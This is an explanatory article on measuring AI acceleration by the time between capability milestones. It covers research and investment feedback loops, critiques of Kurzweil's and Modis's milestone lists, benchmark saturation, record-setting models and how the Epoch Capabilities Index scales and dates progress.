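# Measuring AI acceleration by the time between capability milestones

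## What intervals between AI milestones are meant to show

AI acceleration is a rise in the rate at which artificial intelligence systems become more capable. One way to measure it is to choose a series of capability levels, record when an AI system first reached each one, and count the months between successive dates. If the levels are evenly spaced in capability and the intervals get shorter, AI is improving faster than before.

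Many technologies have had periods of fast progress, but AI is unusual because AI systems can help build their successors. AI companies already use their systems to write code, analyse research papers and generate training data, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report on what would happen if AI took over AI research altogether. Unlike a better battery, a better AI system might do a good deal to design the next one. If this effect were strong enough, the intervals between milestones should shrink, which is why people who worry about runaway progress look at the dates.

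Shorter intervals also leave less time to verify that a new model is safe before it helps build the next one, as Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic makes the Claude models).

### From AI help to shorter intervals

The reasoning goes like this:

1. AI systems do some of the work of AI research.
2. With their help, researchers get through that work faster than they would alone.
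3. So the next advance in AI comes sooner than it otherwise would have.
4. The new system is better at research than the old one and does more of the work, so the advance after that comes sooner still.

A *research feedback loop* occurs when AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. The argument depends mostly on step 4. If AI help made researchers twice as fast and then never improved, the intervals between milestones would shorten once and then level off. There is reason to expect them to keep shrinking only if each new system helps more than the last.

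The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the core of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first one within the twentieth century. In his famous passage on the explosion, he described each machine as better than the last but did not discuss how long each generation would take to arrive.

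In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, quoted Good's passage and added a claim about timing, that progress would bring still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". Because this claim is about intervals, dates can count for or against it. Vinge also wrote that, if he was wrong, hardware performance might begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody had managed to automate the increasingly complex design work on which the trend depended.

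Good and Vinge both began with a machine beyond human ability. Forethought starts a little lower, with AI that can do every task in AI research and development, and asks whether progress would then keep accelerating. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more effort. Progress also faces practical obstacles, since a fixed stock of computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new system can take months. Using a simple economic model, Forethought estimates that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would probably overcome the diminishing returns, and that developers could plausibly find ways around the obstacles. Forethought also warns that it will "definitely be wrong in all sorts of small and subtle ways".

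That estimate concerns a time when AI does the whole job. While people still do the parts that AI cannot, faster AI may only mean a longer wait for people to finish those parts.

Level intervals between milestones are weak evidence that AI contributes nothing to research, because AI could be giving researchers more help every year while the problems get harder at the same rate. Intervals can also shrink for reasons other than AI doing research, such as a new training method that people invented or a large increase in funding.

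### Three patterns, and why two of them look alike

A *capability milestone* is a dated event in which an AI system first reaches a stated level of performance, such as answering half the questions on a particular test. An *interval* is the time between two successive milestones in one series. *Pace* is capability gained per unit of time on a stated scale. When the steps are equal, pace is the inverse of the interval, so shortening the interval from twelve months to six raises the pace from one step a year to two.

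Here are three invented series. Each starts with a milestone at month 0 and has four equal steps after it.

| Pattern | Intervals (months) | Milestones fall in month | Pace (steps per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 0, 12, 24, 36, 48 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| One-off rise in pace | 12, 12, 6, 6 | 0, 12, 24, 30, 36 | 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| Continuing acceleration | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | 0, 12, 21, 27.8, 32.9 | 1, 1.3, 1.8, 2.4 |

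In the constant series, AI improves at the same pace throughout, though the total improvement after four years may be enormous. In the one-off series, something doubles the pace around month 24, and the pace then stays at that new level. In the continuing series, each interval is three-quarters as long as the one before, and this is the only one of the three patterns that a self-strengthening loop predicts.

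It is easy to tell the constant series from the other two. Telling a one-off rise from a continuing acceleration is much harder. Compare the average of the first two intervals with the average of the last two. With the one-off rise it falls from 12 months to 6, and with continuing acceleration it falls from 10.5 to about 6. Someone who knew only those averages would report in both cases that progress had become roughly twice as fast. The finding in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's pace had about doubled in a year is, taken by itself, compatible with either pattern. (METR is an independent group that assesses the risks of AI systems.)

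Even all four intervals may not distinguish a one-off jump from a continuing decline, because the milestone dates are imprecise. A company may hold back a finished model for a few weeks, or a tester may take a month to publish a score. If the month-24 milestone in the one-off series were dated two months earlier, the intervals would change from 12, 12, 6 and 6 months to 12, 10, 8 and 6, and the sudden jump would look like a smooth, continuing decline. Conversely, a late release in the middle of a steady decline can make it look like a sudden jump.

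More intervals would distinguish a one-off speedup from continuing acceleration. The next two would both be 6 months if the speedup was a one-off, and 3.8 and 2.8 months if the acceleration continues. An error of a few weeks could not hide that difference. But an analyst who wants a warning of runaway progress wants the answer before those intervals exist.

Real measurements have run into this difficulty. The research organisation Epoch AI compared eight kinds of growth curve on four measures of AI capability. Its report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes strong evidence of a speed-up on three of them. Across those three, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models (models that produce a chain of intermediate reasoning before they answer) and one for all others. That is close to a one-off rise, but several curves that steepen throughout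 also did well, and Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. Epoch AI also notes that its earlier work on detecting accelerations assumed a single break in the trend, while real accelerations might be more continuous. Fitting a curve with a single break will produce a break even if the acceleration was gradual.

### What the milestones are milestones in

A milestone needs something to measure it on, and most of the public evidence comes from three kinds of measure.

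A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes each benchmark as giving only a narrow picture of what a model can do. Epoch AI estimates that a benchmark also tends to reach saturation within one to three years, which means the best models all score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them.

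The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into a single score per model. Epoch AI works out the relative difficulty of the benchmarks from the results of models tested on several of them. An ECI score is an abstract number, so Epoch AI also publishes curves that show the expected score on each benchmark for a model with a given ECI.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person needs. The time horizon therefore describes how hard a task the model can manage rather than how long the model works. AI agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

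On a benchmark, the milestones might be the first scores above 25%, 50% and 75%. On the ECI they might be every ten points, and on the time horizon every doubling. Saturation limits how many intervals a benchmark can provide. If milestones come every six to twelve months and a benchmark stays useful for at most three years, it yields at most six intervals and often only one or two. The ECI and the time horizon both cover a longer stretch of progress, which is much of their appeal.

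The choice of step can also make a steady doubling look like an acceleration. If a model series starts with a time horizon of one hour that doubles every twelve months, the interval between doublings is always 12 months. But the intervals between added hours, from one hour to two, two to three and so on, are 12, 7, 5 and 3.9 months. That looks more dramatic than the continuing acceleration in the table, even though the doubling is steady. Neither count is wrong, but a claim that the intervals are shrinking has no definite meaning without a stated scale. For time horizons, the usual convention is to count doublings.

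### Research loop and investment loop

AI can speed up its own progress by earning money, even if it does no research. Forethought traces AI progress to two sources, more computing power and better software. Developers can use more computing power by spending more on it or because hardware researchers have made it cheaper. Software, in Forethought's usage, covers nearly everything else, from a model's basic design to the way it acquires its training data. In the simplest form of the research loop, AI systems find software improvements, and the improved systems find more. The *investment loop* works through computing power. A better model brings in more revenue, which developers spend on more chips to train a still better model.

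Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes this second mechanism as a flywheel. By his figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold when he wrote in 2026. He attributes this acceleration to Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so as Anthropic's share rose, the combined growth rate moved towards Anthropic's. This would happen even if neither company's growth sped up. If Anthropic merely kept up its old rate, the combined growth rate would level off near tenfold after a one-off rise spread over several years.

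The investment loop and the research loop both shorten the intervals, so they can't be distinguished by the dates alone. The investment loop could run even at a company where people did all the research, if its products sold well, and the extra progress would come with faster growth in computing power. The research loop could in principle run on a fixed stock of chips, and Forethought holds hardware constant to study that case. In practice the loops mix, because more chips can run more AI researchers and faster research gives a company better products to sell.

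Whether AI acceleration depends on hardware matters for policy. Forethought observes that most proposals for governing AI work through hardware, for instance by tracking who holds the chips or by requiring safety tests for systems trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Such rules suit a world in which progress is limited by how fast factories can make chips. If software alone could sustain the acceleration, computing power would soon stop being a reliable guide to what the leading developers had built.

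The speed-up that Epoch AI found came at about the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. Over the same few months, developers also gave models more computing power to use while answering and relied more heavily on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. People could have made all of those changes without help from AI. To infer a feedback loop, one would therefore have to show that the intervals keep shrinking after the first drop and that AI's own contribution to the research is the reason. Milestone dates can help show whether the intervals are shrinking. Finding the cause also requires knowing how much of the research AI does, how much slower the research would go without it, and how computing power, money and staff changed over the same period.

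## Choosing which events count as milestones

People have used several kinds of events as AI milestones: fixed scores on a benchmark, the saturation of a benchmark, parity with humans, new records, new model generations, and named stages such as "automated coder", a forecasters' term for an AI system that could take over the programming at an AI company. The choice can determine the result, because some ways of listing events make the intervals shrink regardless of what actually happened. The best-known example is a list that covers the whole history of life and technology.

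### Kurzweil's shrinking gaps

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argued in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that biological and technological change has been accelerating all along. One of his main pieces of evidence is a graph that plots how long ago each major event happened against the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the number of years by ten. The points lie close to a straight line, and the gaps between events shrink from geological ages to decades.

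The data came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, whose *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002) collected thirteen lists of major events between the big bang and the present. They included Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year, and lists from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History. Modis sorted the 302 dates on these lists into time buckets that grow wider the further back they go, and turned each cluster of dates into one of 28 "canonical" milestones.

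He wanted to know how much complexity each milestone had added to the world. Since nobody knows how to measure that directly, he defined it through the dates:

importance = change in complexity × time until the next milestone

Modis then assumed that all the milestones were about equally important, reasoning that a list of only the greatest events will contain events of similar weight. Under this assumption, the change in complexity at a milestone equals a constant divided by the interval before the next one. If that interval is half as long, the jump in complexity is twice as large by definition. So the rising complexity in his graphs is calculated from the shrinking intervals and can't be used to check them.

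In *The Singularity Myth*, a review of Kurzweil's book, Modis (2006) objected to the book's use of his own data. He had tried to find independent lists of milestones but had not quite succeeded. One list came without dates, so he supplied them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. The other twelve lists heavily influenced both. Kurzweil then added the average of thirteen of these lists, which was not independent of them, and claimed evidence from fifteen independent sources.

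Of the twelve lists by other people in Modis's data, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century at all, even though people often complain that such lists contain too many recent events because everyone knows more about the recent past. Sagan's calendar format also blurred its dates. Modis gave this neglect of the twentieth century as one of his two reasons for adding a list of his own. Some of the milestones of the last hundred years therefore rest on a single entry, so the shortest gaps, which matter most to the claim of acceleration, have the least independent support. A single entry has no spread from which to estimate an error, so Modis assigned it the average error of the others.

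The logarithmic axes make matters worse. If a list has events from 1,000,000, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, the gaps between them are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years. Each gap is nine-tenths of the age of the event that opens it, so the points form a straight line on a log-log plot. A list-maker could produce this line even if important events occurred at a constant rate, by picking about as many from the last hundred years as from the nine hundred before them, and about as many again from the nine thousand before those. Someone with the same habits making a list in the year 1000 would have found the gaps shrinking towards the year 1000.

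Modis's buckets have a similar effect. They narrow towards the present and each contains one milestone, so the milestones have to get closer together. This is true even though he chose the buckets to hold one cluster each and reports that he first saw the clusters on ordinary linear graphs.

Kurzweil answered one critic of the graph, the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who had cited Kevin Drum's attempt to extend its straight line. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) called the extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that a straight line can be extended only if the time axis is linear and there is some reason to think that the growth will not saturate. He said the graphs were meant only to show that there has been an acceleration. This is a fair reply about forecasting, but it doesn't defend the choice of events, because a biased choice would also produce the acceleration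 the graphs show.

Modis used the list to forecast by fitting two curves to the 28 milestones, but the fits could not settle whether change would keep accelerating or slow down. Under the exponential curve, each interval is about 47% as long as the one before it: 13.4 years, then 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on. Intervals that keep shrinking by the same factor add up to a finite total, here 13.4 / (1 − 0.47), or about 25 years. If the count starts in 1995, the date Modis gave to the Internet, infinitely many milestones should have arrived by about 2020. Modis (2012) points out in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that the pattern implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. Under the logistic curve, an S shape that starts like an exponential and then levels off, the rate of change had peaked around 1990 and the next milestone was 38 years away. The statistical fit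 gave the logistic a confidence level of 70% and the exponential 30%, but Modis later wrote that the uncertainties were too large to take these fits seriously.

Later events should have decided between the two curves. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, a follow-up with two more decades of data, Modis counts no milestones in 2008, 2015 or 2018, when the exponential curve predicted them. Someone who preferred the exponential could nominate the smartphone for 2008 and perhaps the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for 2018. Nothing in the method rules this out. Modis expected the next milestone around 2033 and suggested that it might be a cluster of achievements in fields including AI. Then, in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted AI as a milestone that had already arrived, comparable to the Internet,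 and moved the next one to around 2050. Some revision is reasonable because the new study used a different set of 14 milestones. But if the same person can count an event as future in one paper and past in another, the intervals depend on the judgment of whoever chooses the milestones.

### Four rules for choosing

Kurzweil's case suggests four requirements.

First, the analyst should fix the list of milestones before seeing their dates. A rule such as "every ten points on this index" can be written down today and applied for years, whereas a list of the most important advances so far can only be written after they have happened. Second, the steps between milestones should be equal in size on a scale that does not depend on the dates, unlike Modis's complexity, which did. If later steps are smaller, the time between milestones will shrink even if the pace of progress is constant.

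Third, a stranger should be able to check whether and when each milestone happened. Fourth, two people who apply the same rule should end up with the same list. Meeting the third requirement doesn't guarantee meeting the fourth. For example, the launch date of the first smartphone is easy to check, but whether the launch belongs on the list is a matter of taste.

It is hard to satisfy all four at once. *A fixed score on a benchmark* comes close. A milestone such as "the first model above 75% on this test" can be set in advance, and anyone with the published results can find the date it was reached. But equal increases in score may not be equal increases in capability. The step from 80% to 90% may consist of ordinary questions, while the step from 90% to 100% may consist of the hardest ones, along with a few whose official answers are wrong.

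A high score can also mean less than it seems to. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The best models of the time scored above 90% on two standard tests of this task. On the later rounds of a harder test, made of examples that people wrote to fool strong models, the best models could not get past 50%. A milestone date for "90% on language inference" would have been accurate, but only for a fairly narrow skill.

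*Saturation* shows when a harder test is needed, but it is a flawed milestone because a flat curve can mean several things. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) examines results from computer vision and language processing and finds three typical patterns: the best score on a benchmark climbs steadily for years, rises and then stays flat, or stagnates and then rises suddenly. Someone who dated saturation to the flat stretch before a sudden rise would mistake a lack of progress for completion of the task.

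*Parity with humans* is an appealing milestone because it compares AI with something people care about, but its date depends on which humans set the standard. A paid volunteer working quickly will set a very different standard from a specialist with an afternoon to spare. Kiela and colleagues remark that models surpass human performance only "according to the narrow criteria used to define human performance". Models had beaten the human score on SQuAD1.1, a well-known reading test, but remained far behind people on a version with questions written to trip models up. Often there is no human score to compare with. Kiela and colleagues also built Dynabench, an online platform where people write questions to defeat the current best models, and *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023; NLU stands for natural language understanding) found that most Dynabench tasks had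 no reported human score.

*A new model generation* is the milestone that the public notices. OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020, GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, at intervals of about 34 and 29 months. This could be a slight acceleration, but the intervals depend on how OpenAI numbers its models. In Epoch AI's table of scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-4.5 has 137.6 points, fewer than the 142.7 of o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier under a different naming scheme. GPT-5.5 followed GPT-5 in under nine months. It is also hard to tell whether two generations are equal steps. When Epoch AI compared the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, it had to use the benchmarks that were prominent in each period, and it noted that no single objective measure of long-term improvement exists.

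Shorter gaps between versions might even be a sign of slower growth. Modis argues that product life cycles get shorter as a technology approaches its ceiling. In his example, a labourer who loads computers onto trucks notices that the names on the boxes are changing three times as often, and infers that the technology is about 87% exhausted. That figure depends on the strong assumption that a long run of small S-curves adds up to one large S-curve in a regular way. Nobody has shown that AI models fit this pattern. Even without that assumption, a company can release new versions of a product more often because each contains less that is new.

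*Named stages* such as "automated coder" are the most relevant to the feedback argument, because they describe how much of the research AI could do, but they are also the hardest to date. An AI system might write nearly all of a company's code while engineers still decide what to build and fix what goes wrong, and observers could disagree for a year about whether it had reached the stage. A forecaster can reduce the problem by specifying a test in advance, such as a list of projects the system must finish without help, which makes the named stage much like a fixed score.

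### Why benchmarks wear out faster

People often cite the shrinking lifetimes of benchmarks as evidence that AI progress is accelerating. Kiela and colleagues write that models used to take decades to pass estimates of human performance on a benchmark, and that by 2021 they routinely did so within a few years. *Dynatask* (2022), which describes a system for building benchmarks on the Dynabench platform, gives rough figures for how long six well-known benchmarks took to saturate.

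| Benchmark | Task | Introduced | Time to saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | Transcribing telephone conversations | 1992 | Several years |
| MNIST | Reading handwritten digits | 1998 | Several years |
| ImageNet | Naming objects in photographs | 2009 | Several years |
| SQuAD | Answering questions about a passage | 2016 | About a year |
| GLUE | A set of language-understanding tasks | 2018 | About a year |
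| SuperGLUE | A harder successor to GLUE | 2019 | About a year |

The drop is real, but the figures are rough. "Several years" and "about a year" are too coarse to show whether benchmark lifetimes kept falling within either group. Human parity and saturation are also different events, so the "decades" and "several years" figures need not match. It isn't clear that the drop continued, since Epoch AI's later estimate of one to three years is no shorter than GLUE's lifetime. On this evidence, lifetimes fell once, between ImageNet and SQuAD, and have stayed about the same since.

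Some of the drop probably reflects faster progress. Kiela and colleagues credit more computing power and a series of inventions, including the transformer and training a model on large amounts of text before adapting it to a task. But at least three other things shorten lifetimes even when AI improves at the same pace as before.

How long a test lasts depends partly on how difficult it is at launch. Suppose that capability grows by 10 points a year on some scale. A test that requires 50 points more than the best current model has will last five years, and one that requires 10 points more will last one year. If test-makers used to set distant goals and now aim just past the current models, lifetimes would fall by four-fifths with no change in the pace of progress. Test-makers have good reason to aim close, since a test can't rank models that all score near zero. The GLUE paper described solving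 the benchmark as "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods", but models saturated it within a year. Dynabench takes this approach furthest. People write its questions against the best model available, so each new round starts just beyond what that model can do.

Developers also train models to do well on the tests. A popular benchmark gives researchers a common goal and a public ranking, and the more laboratories work on it, the sooner one of them will reach a top score. Test-makers sometimes supply training data too. The examples that people write on Dynabench are used both to evaluate models and to train their successors, and earlier experiments had shown that this kind of training can remove some of a model's blind spots. Such gains may not extend beyond the test. If models improve faster on benchmarks than on comparable tasks that nobody trains for, benchmark dates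 will show an acceleration that users would not notice.

Finally, the test itself may change. *Dynatask* is designed to let benchmark owners revise a test once models saturate the original version, so one name can cover several tests of different difficulty. Scores also depend on the set-up. GPT-3, given only a few examples, did barely better than chance on the adversarial language-inference set, while other models trained on the task did much better. A milestone could therefore have several dates unless it specifies the question set, the examples or training provided, and the tools allowed. Anyone who compares a strict early test with a lenient later one will underestimate the time between milestones.

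A benchmark's lifetime, from release to saturation, is a poor interval to use because test-makers choose the release date, and the saturation date depends on how hard they make the test. The time between two fixed scores on one unchanged test is better because it doesn't depend on the release date, and the test's difficulty is the same at both points.

### New records and the number of releases

A *record-setting model* is one that scores higher than every model released before it. Records are plentiful and easy to check, and they won't run out as long as someone keeps making better tests. However, their frequency depends on how often companies release models.

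Suppose that the best score anyone could achieve rises steadily by one point a month, and that each new model reaches it.

| New model every | Records per year | Interval between records | Gain per record | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 | 4 months | 4 points | 12 points a year |
| 2 months | 6 | 2 months | 2 points | 12 points a year |

If developers spread the same progress over twice as many releases, the time between releases and the gain per release both halve, and the pace of progress stays the same. An analyst who looked only at the release dates would report that the pace had doubled.

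In reality most releases set no record. Many are small, cheap models, and others come from companies that are behind. To allow for this, we can assume that models come out at random times and that each falls short of the best achievable score by a random amount between 0 and 10 points. With *n* releases a year, growth of *g* points a year and a largest shortfall of *m* points, the number of records per year is about √(π*ng*/2*m*) if releases are frequent. For 12 releases a year that is about 4.8 records, or one every 2.5 months. For 24 releases it is about 6.7, or one every 1.8 months. Here the intervals shrink by about 30% instead of 50%, because many of the extra models score below a recent record. The acceleration is false in both versions, since *g* stays the same, but its size depends on how many of the new models are serious attempts at the top score.

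Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported in July 2026 that GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, from March 2023 to February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks each. That is about a seventh of GPT-4's time in the lead, but the rate of progress on the same index only a little more than doubled. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and by 14 points a year for reasoning models.

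Much of the difference arises because more models now score near the record. During the 352 days that GPT-4 led, only one other model in Epoch AI's table came within three points of it, a later version of GPT-4. In the ten months to 9 June 2026, 14 releases in the table beat the standing record or came within three points of it. The Decoder's news report on the finding, *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, interprets it partly as a measure of fiercer competition and notes that new leaders now arrive sooner but improve on the previous leader by less.

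The Decoder also writes that the lead "changed hands" 17 times, but in Epoch AI's September data it passed to a different company only nine of those times. The other eight times, one OpenAI model displaced another. Five of those eight new leaders were "Pro" versions or numbered models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.5, released in a run of frequent updates. OpenAI could have held back some of these and released fewer, larger updates.

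The period since reasoning models appeared shows how new records and the pace of progress can diverge. The table below divides this period into two stretches of similar length, before and after the release of GPT-5. The calculation uses the dates and scores in Epoch AI's September table.

| Period | Records | Average interval | Average gain | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 to 7 August 2025 | 5 | 66 days | 2.7 points | 14.8 points a year |
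| 7 August 2025 to 9 June 2026 | 7 | 44 days | 1.8 points | 14.9 points a year |

The average interval between records fell by a third, but the pace of improvement hardly changed because the new records were set by smaller margins. In the earlier period, o1 beat the previous record by 6 points, and it took over three months for another model to pass it. Crowding can't explain the shorter intervals this time, because the number of releases at or near the top was about the same in both periods, 15 and then 14. Chance could explain them, since there were only five records in one period and seven in the other. Either way, the shorter intervals are not evidence of acceleration, at least on this scale.

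Many of the records were set by margins too small to be sure of. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, while o1-mini beat the previous record by 6.6, yet each counts as one record. Epoch AI warns that it treats any increase as a change at the top, that some of these increases fall within the margin of error, and that scores shift slightly whenever it adds benchmarks and recalculates the index. Such a shift has already changed the list of records. In the July analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 points to 161.0. In the September data, Claude Fable 5 leads by 162.5 to 161.7, which adds a record in June. Both versions have 17 record-setters after GPT-4, but the models on the two lists differ.

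An analyst could count a new leader only when it beats the last counted leader by a minimum margin. With a margin of at least two points, the 17 record-setters in the September data shrink to nine. This removes the trivial records but creates new close calls, with Gemini 2.5 Pro falling 0.04 points short of the margin and GPT-5.2 Pro clearing it by 0.01. The steps also remain unequal, since a model that gains six points counts the same as one that barely clears the margin. To make the steps equal, the analyst has to set fixed score levels, say every five points, and date the first model to reach each one.

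## Scoring models on one scale and dating each step

Researchers can easily set a milestone every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The intervals between milestones can change by months depending on what five points amount to and on which day a model reached a given level, both of which are harder to determine.

### From test results to one number

Epoch AI assumes that one number, capability, describes each model, and that each benchmark has a difficulty on the same scale. Chess sites do something similar when they rate both players and puzzles, so that they can predict who will solve what. Each benchmark also has a slope, which measures how quickly scores on it climb as models improve. The formula is

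expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, a model three units above it 95%, and a model two units below it 12%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores go from almost nothing to almost full marks over a narrow range of capability, so the benchmark saturates quickly.

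Overlapping benchmarks link old models to new ones. Suppose an old model and a new model share no test, but a third model has taken one test with each of them, and both tests have a slope of 1. On the old test, the old model scores 50% and the third model 95%, so the third model is about 3 units more capable. On the new test, the third model scores 12% and the new model 50%, so the new model is another 2 units ahead, or about 5 units more capable than the old one. Neither test alone could have measured that gap well, because the old model would score under 1% on the new test and the new model over 99% on the old one.

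In practice nobody knows the slopes and difficulties beforehand, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the models' capabilities, choosing the values that come closest to reproducing all its results for about 200 models and 40 benchmarks. In its launch announcement, Epoch AI explains that a model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. Chess ratings work the same way, since a player's rating depends on the ratings of the people they beat. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks before Epoch AI gives it a score.

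The fit leaves the units open. If someone added 7 to every capability and every difficulty, no expected score would change. Nor would any change if they multiplied both by ten and divided the slopes by ten. Epoch AI settles the matter by giving two models fixed scores, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. If C stands for a model's capability before rescaling, then

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

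On the original scale, the best models improved by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. On the rescaled index, that distance is 12.4 points.

### Why old scores move

Because Epoch AI estimates model scores and benchmark difficulties together, a new result can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. If a strong new model does worse than expected on a benchmark, the estimated difficulty of that benchmark goes up, and the scores of older models that did well on it rise slightly.

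The scale is fixed by two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, and GPT-5, released in 2025, so a new estimate of the gap between them can also change every score above GPT-5. Suppose new data widen the estimated gap by 5%. The gap still has to equal 20 points, so each point now covers more capability, and a model that used to score 160 drops to 159.5.

Most of the shifts are small. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 in an early edition of Epoch AI's data, 153.43 in July 2026 and 153.06 in September. Meta's Muse Spark fell further, from 154.57 in July to 152.56 in September. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro changed order between July and September, and had already swapped places once since June, when ProPakistani reported Claude Fable 5 ahead by 161 points to 160.

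A change of a third of a point in a model's score can move a milestone by weeks. GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December 2025, scored 154.72 in Epoch AI's July data, so no model reached 155 until 5 February 2026. In the September data it scores 155.07, which makes the 155-point milestone 56 days earlier, although the model itself has not changed. An analyst who adds a new milestone should therefore recompute all the dates from the same edition of the data.

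Even within one edition, many crossings are uncertain. In Epoch AI's September table, the 90% interval for GPT-5.2 Pro runs from 153.0 to 157.2, so the model is about as likely as not to have passed 155. The intervals are also wider for recent leaders. They span 3.2 points for o3, 5.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 6.4 for Claude Fable 5, and the last two are both wider than a five-point step.

Saturation probably explains part of this. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, gives a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On the logistic curve, going from 98% to 99% takes as much extra capability as going from 50% to 67%. Near the top of a test, a large difference in capability can therefore change only one or two answers, which is too few to measure the difference precisely.

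### What a point is worth

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a jump from 140 to 150. The formula does imply that five extra points multiply a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor wherever the model starts. But this applies only to benchmark scores under an assumed curve, so the two jumps may not be equally large in a broader sense, such as usefulness to a researcher.

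The objection is that general capability has no natural unit. Anyone can check that two one-metre rods laid end to end are as long as a two-metre rod, but nobody knows how to do the equivalent check for two improvements in AI. Benchmark results rank models well, but the distances between models depend on Epoch AI's choice of the logistic function. A different S-shaped curve might fit the same results about as well and space the models differently.

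With a free choice of spacing, one can make shrinking intervals constant. Take the invented series in which each interval is three-quarters as long as the one before, and give each level a new number:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level on the original scale | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Month reached | 0 | 12 | 21 | 27.8 | 32.8 |
| Level on the new scale | 0 | 1 | 1.75 | 2.31 | 2.73 |

Both scales put the models in the same order. The intervals between levels fall from 12 months to 5.1 on the original scale but are always exactly 12 months on the new one, because it measures capability by the date in months, divided by 12. This method works on any series that keeps rising.

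The same trick can be applied to the real index, which rises by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. The pace becomes constant if each point gained since o1-mini, one of the earliest reasoning models, is worth only 6/14 of an earlier point. The advance from GPT-4 to o1-mini was 10.5 points, and the advance from o1-mini to GPT-5 was 13.4, which the discount reduces to 5.7. Anyone who explains away the speed-up like this therefore has to believe that AI improved nearly twice as much between GPT-4 and o1-mini as between o1-mini and GPT-5. That is possible, but believing it would require a reason other than the fact that it makes the line straight.

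Fixing the scale in advance answers most of the objection. An analyst who does so can't tailor the scale to later dates, so the results can still be surprising. Even if nobody can say what a point is worth in absolute terms, a best score that rises in a straight line for two years and then starts to curve upwards shows that something has changed, though the change may be in the tests.

A speed-up that appears on only one scale may come from the way that scale spaces its levels, so it helps to use several. The speed-up that Epoch AI found on three out of four measures is harder to dismiss, but those measures overlap in subject. If newer programming and mathematics tests happen to separate reasoning models more sharply than older tests did, several scales could show the same false acceleration. Epoch AI wants to add benchmarks outside those two fields, and warns that progress may not have sped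 up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Another reply is to tie the index to an outside measure. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. On that conversion, each five-point step means that AI can manage tasks that take people twice as long, which is easier to grasp than an abstract score. The conversion still depends on the choice to count doublings rather than added hours, and on which people METR asked for the human times. It also describes the models available at launch and may not hold for later ones.

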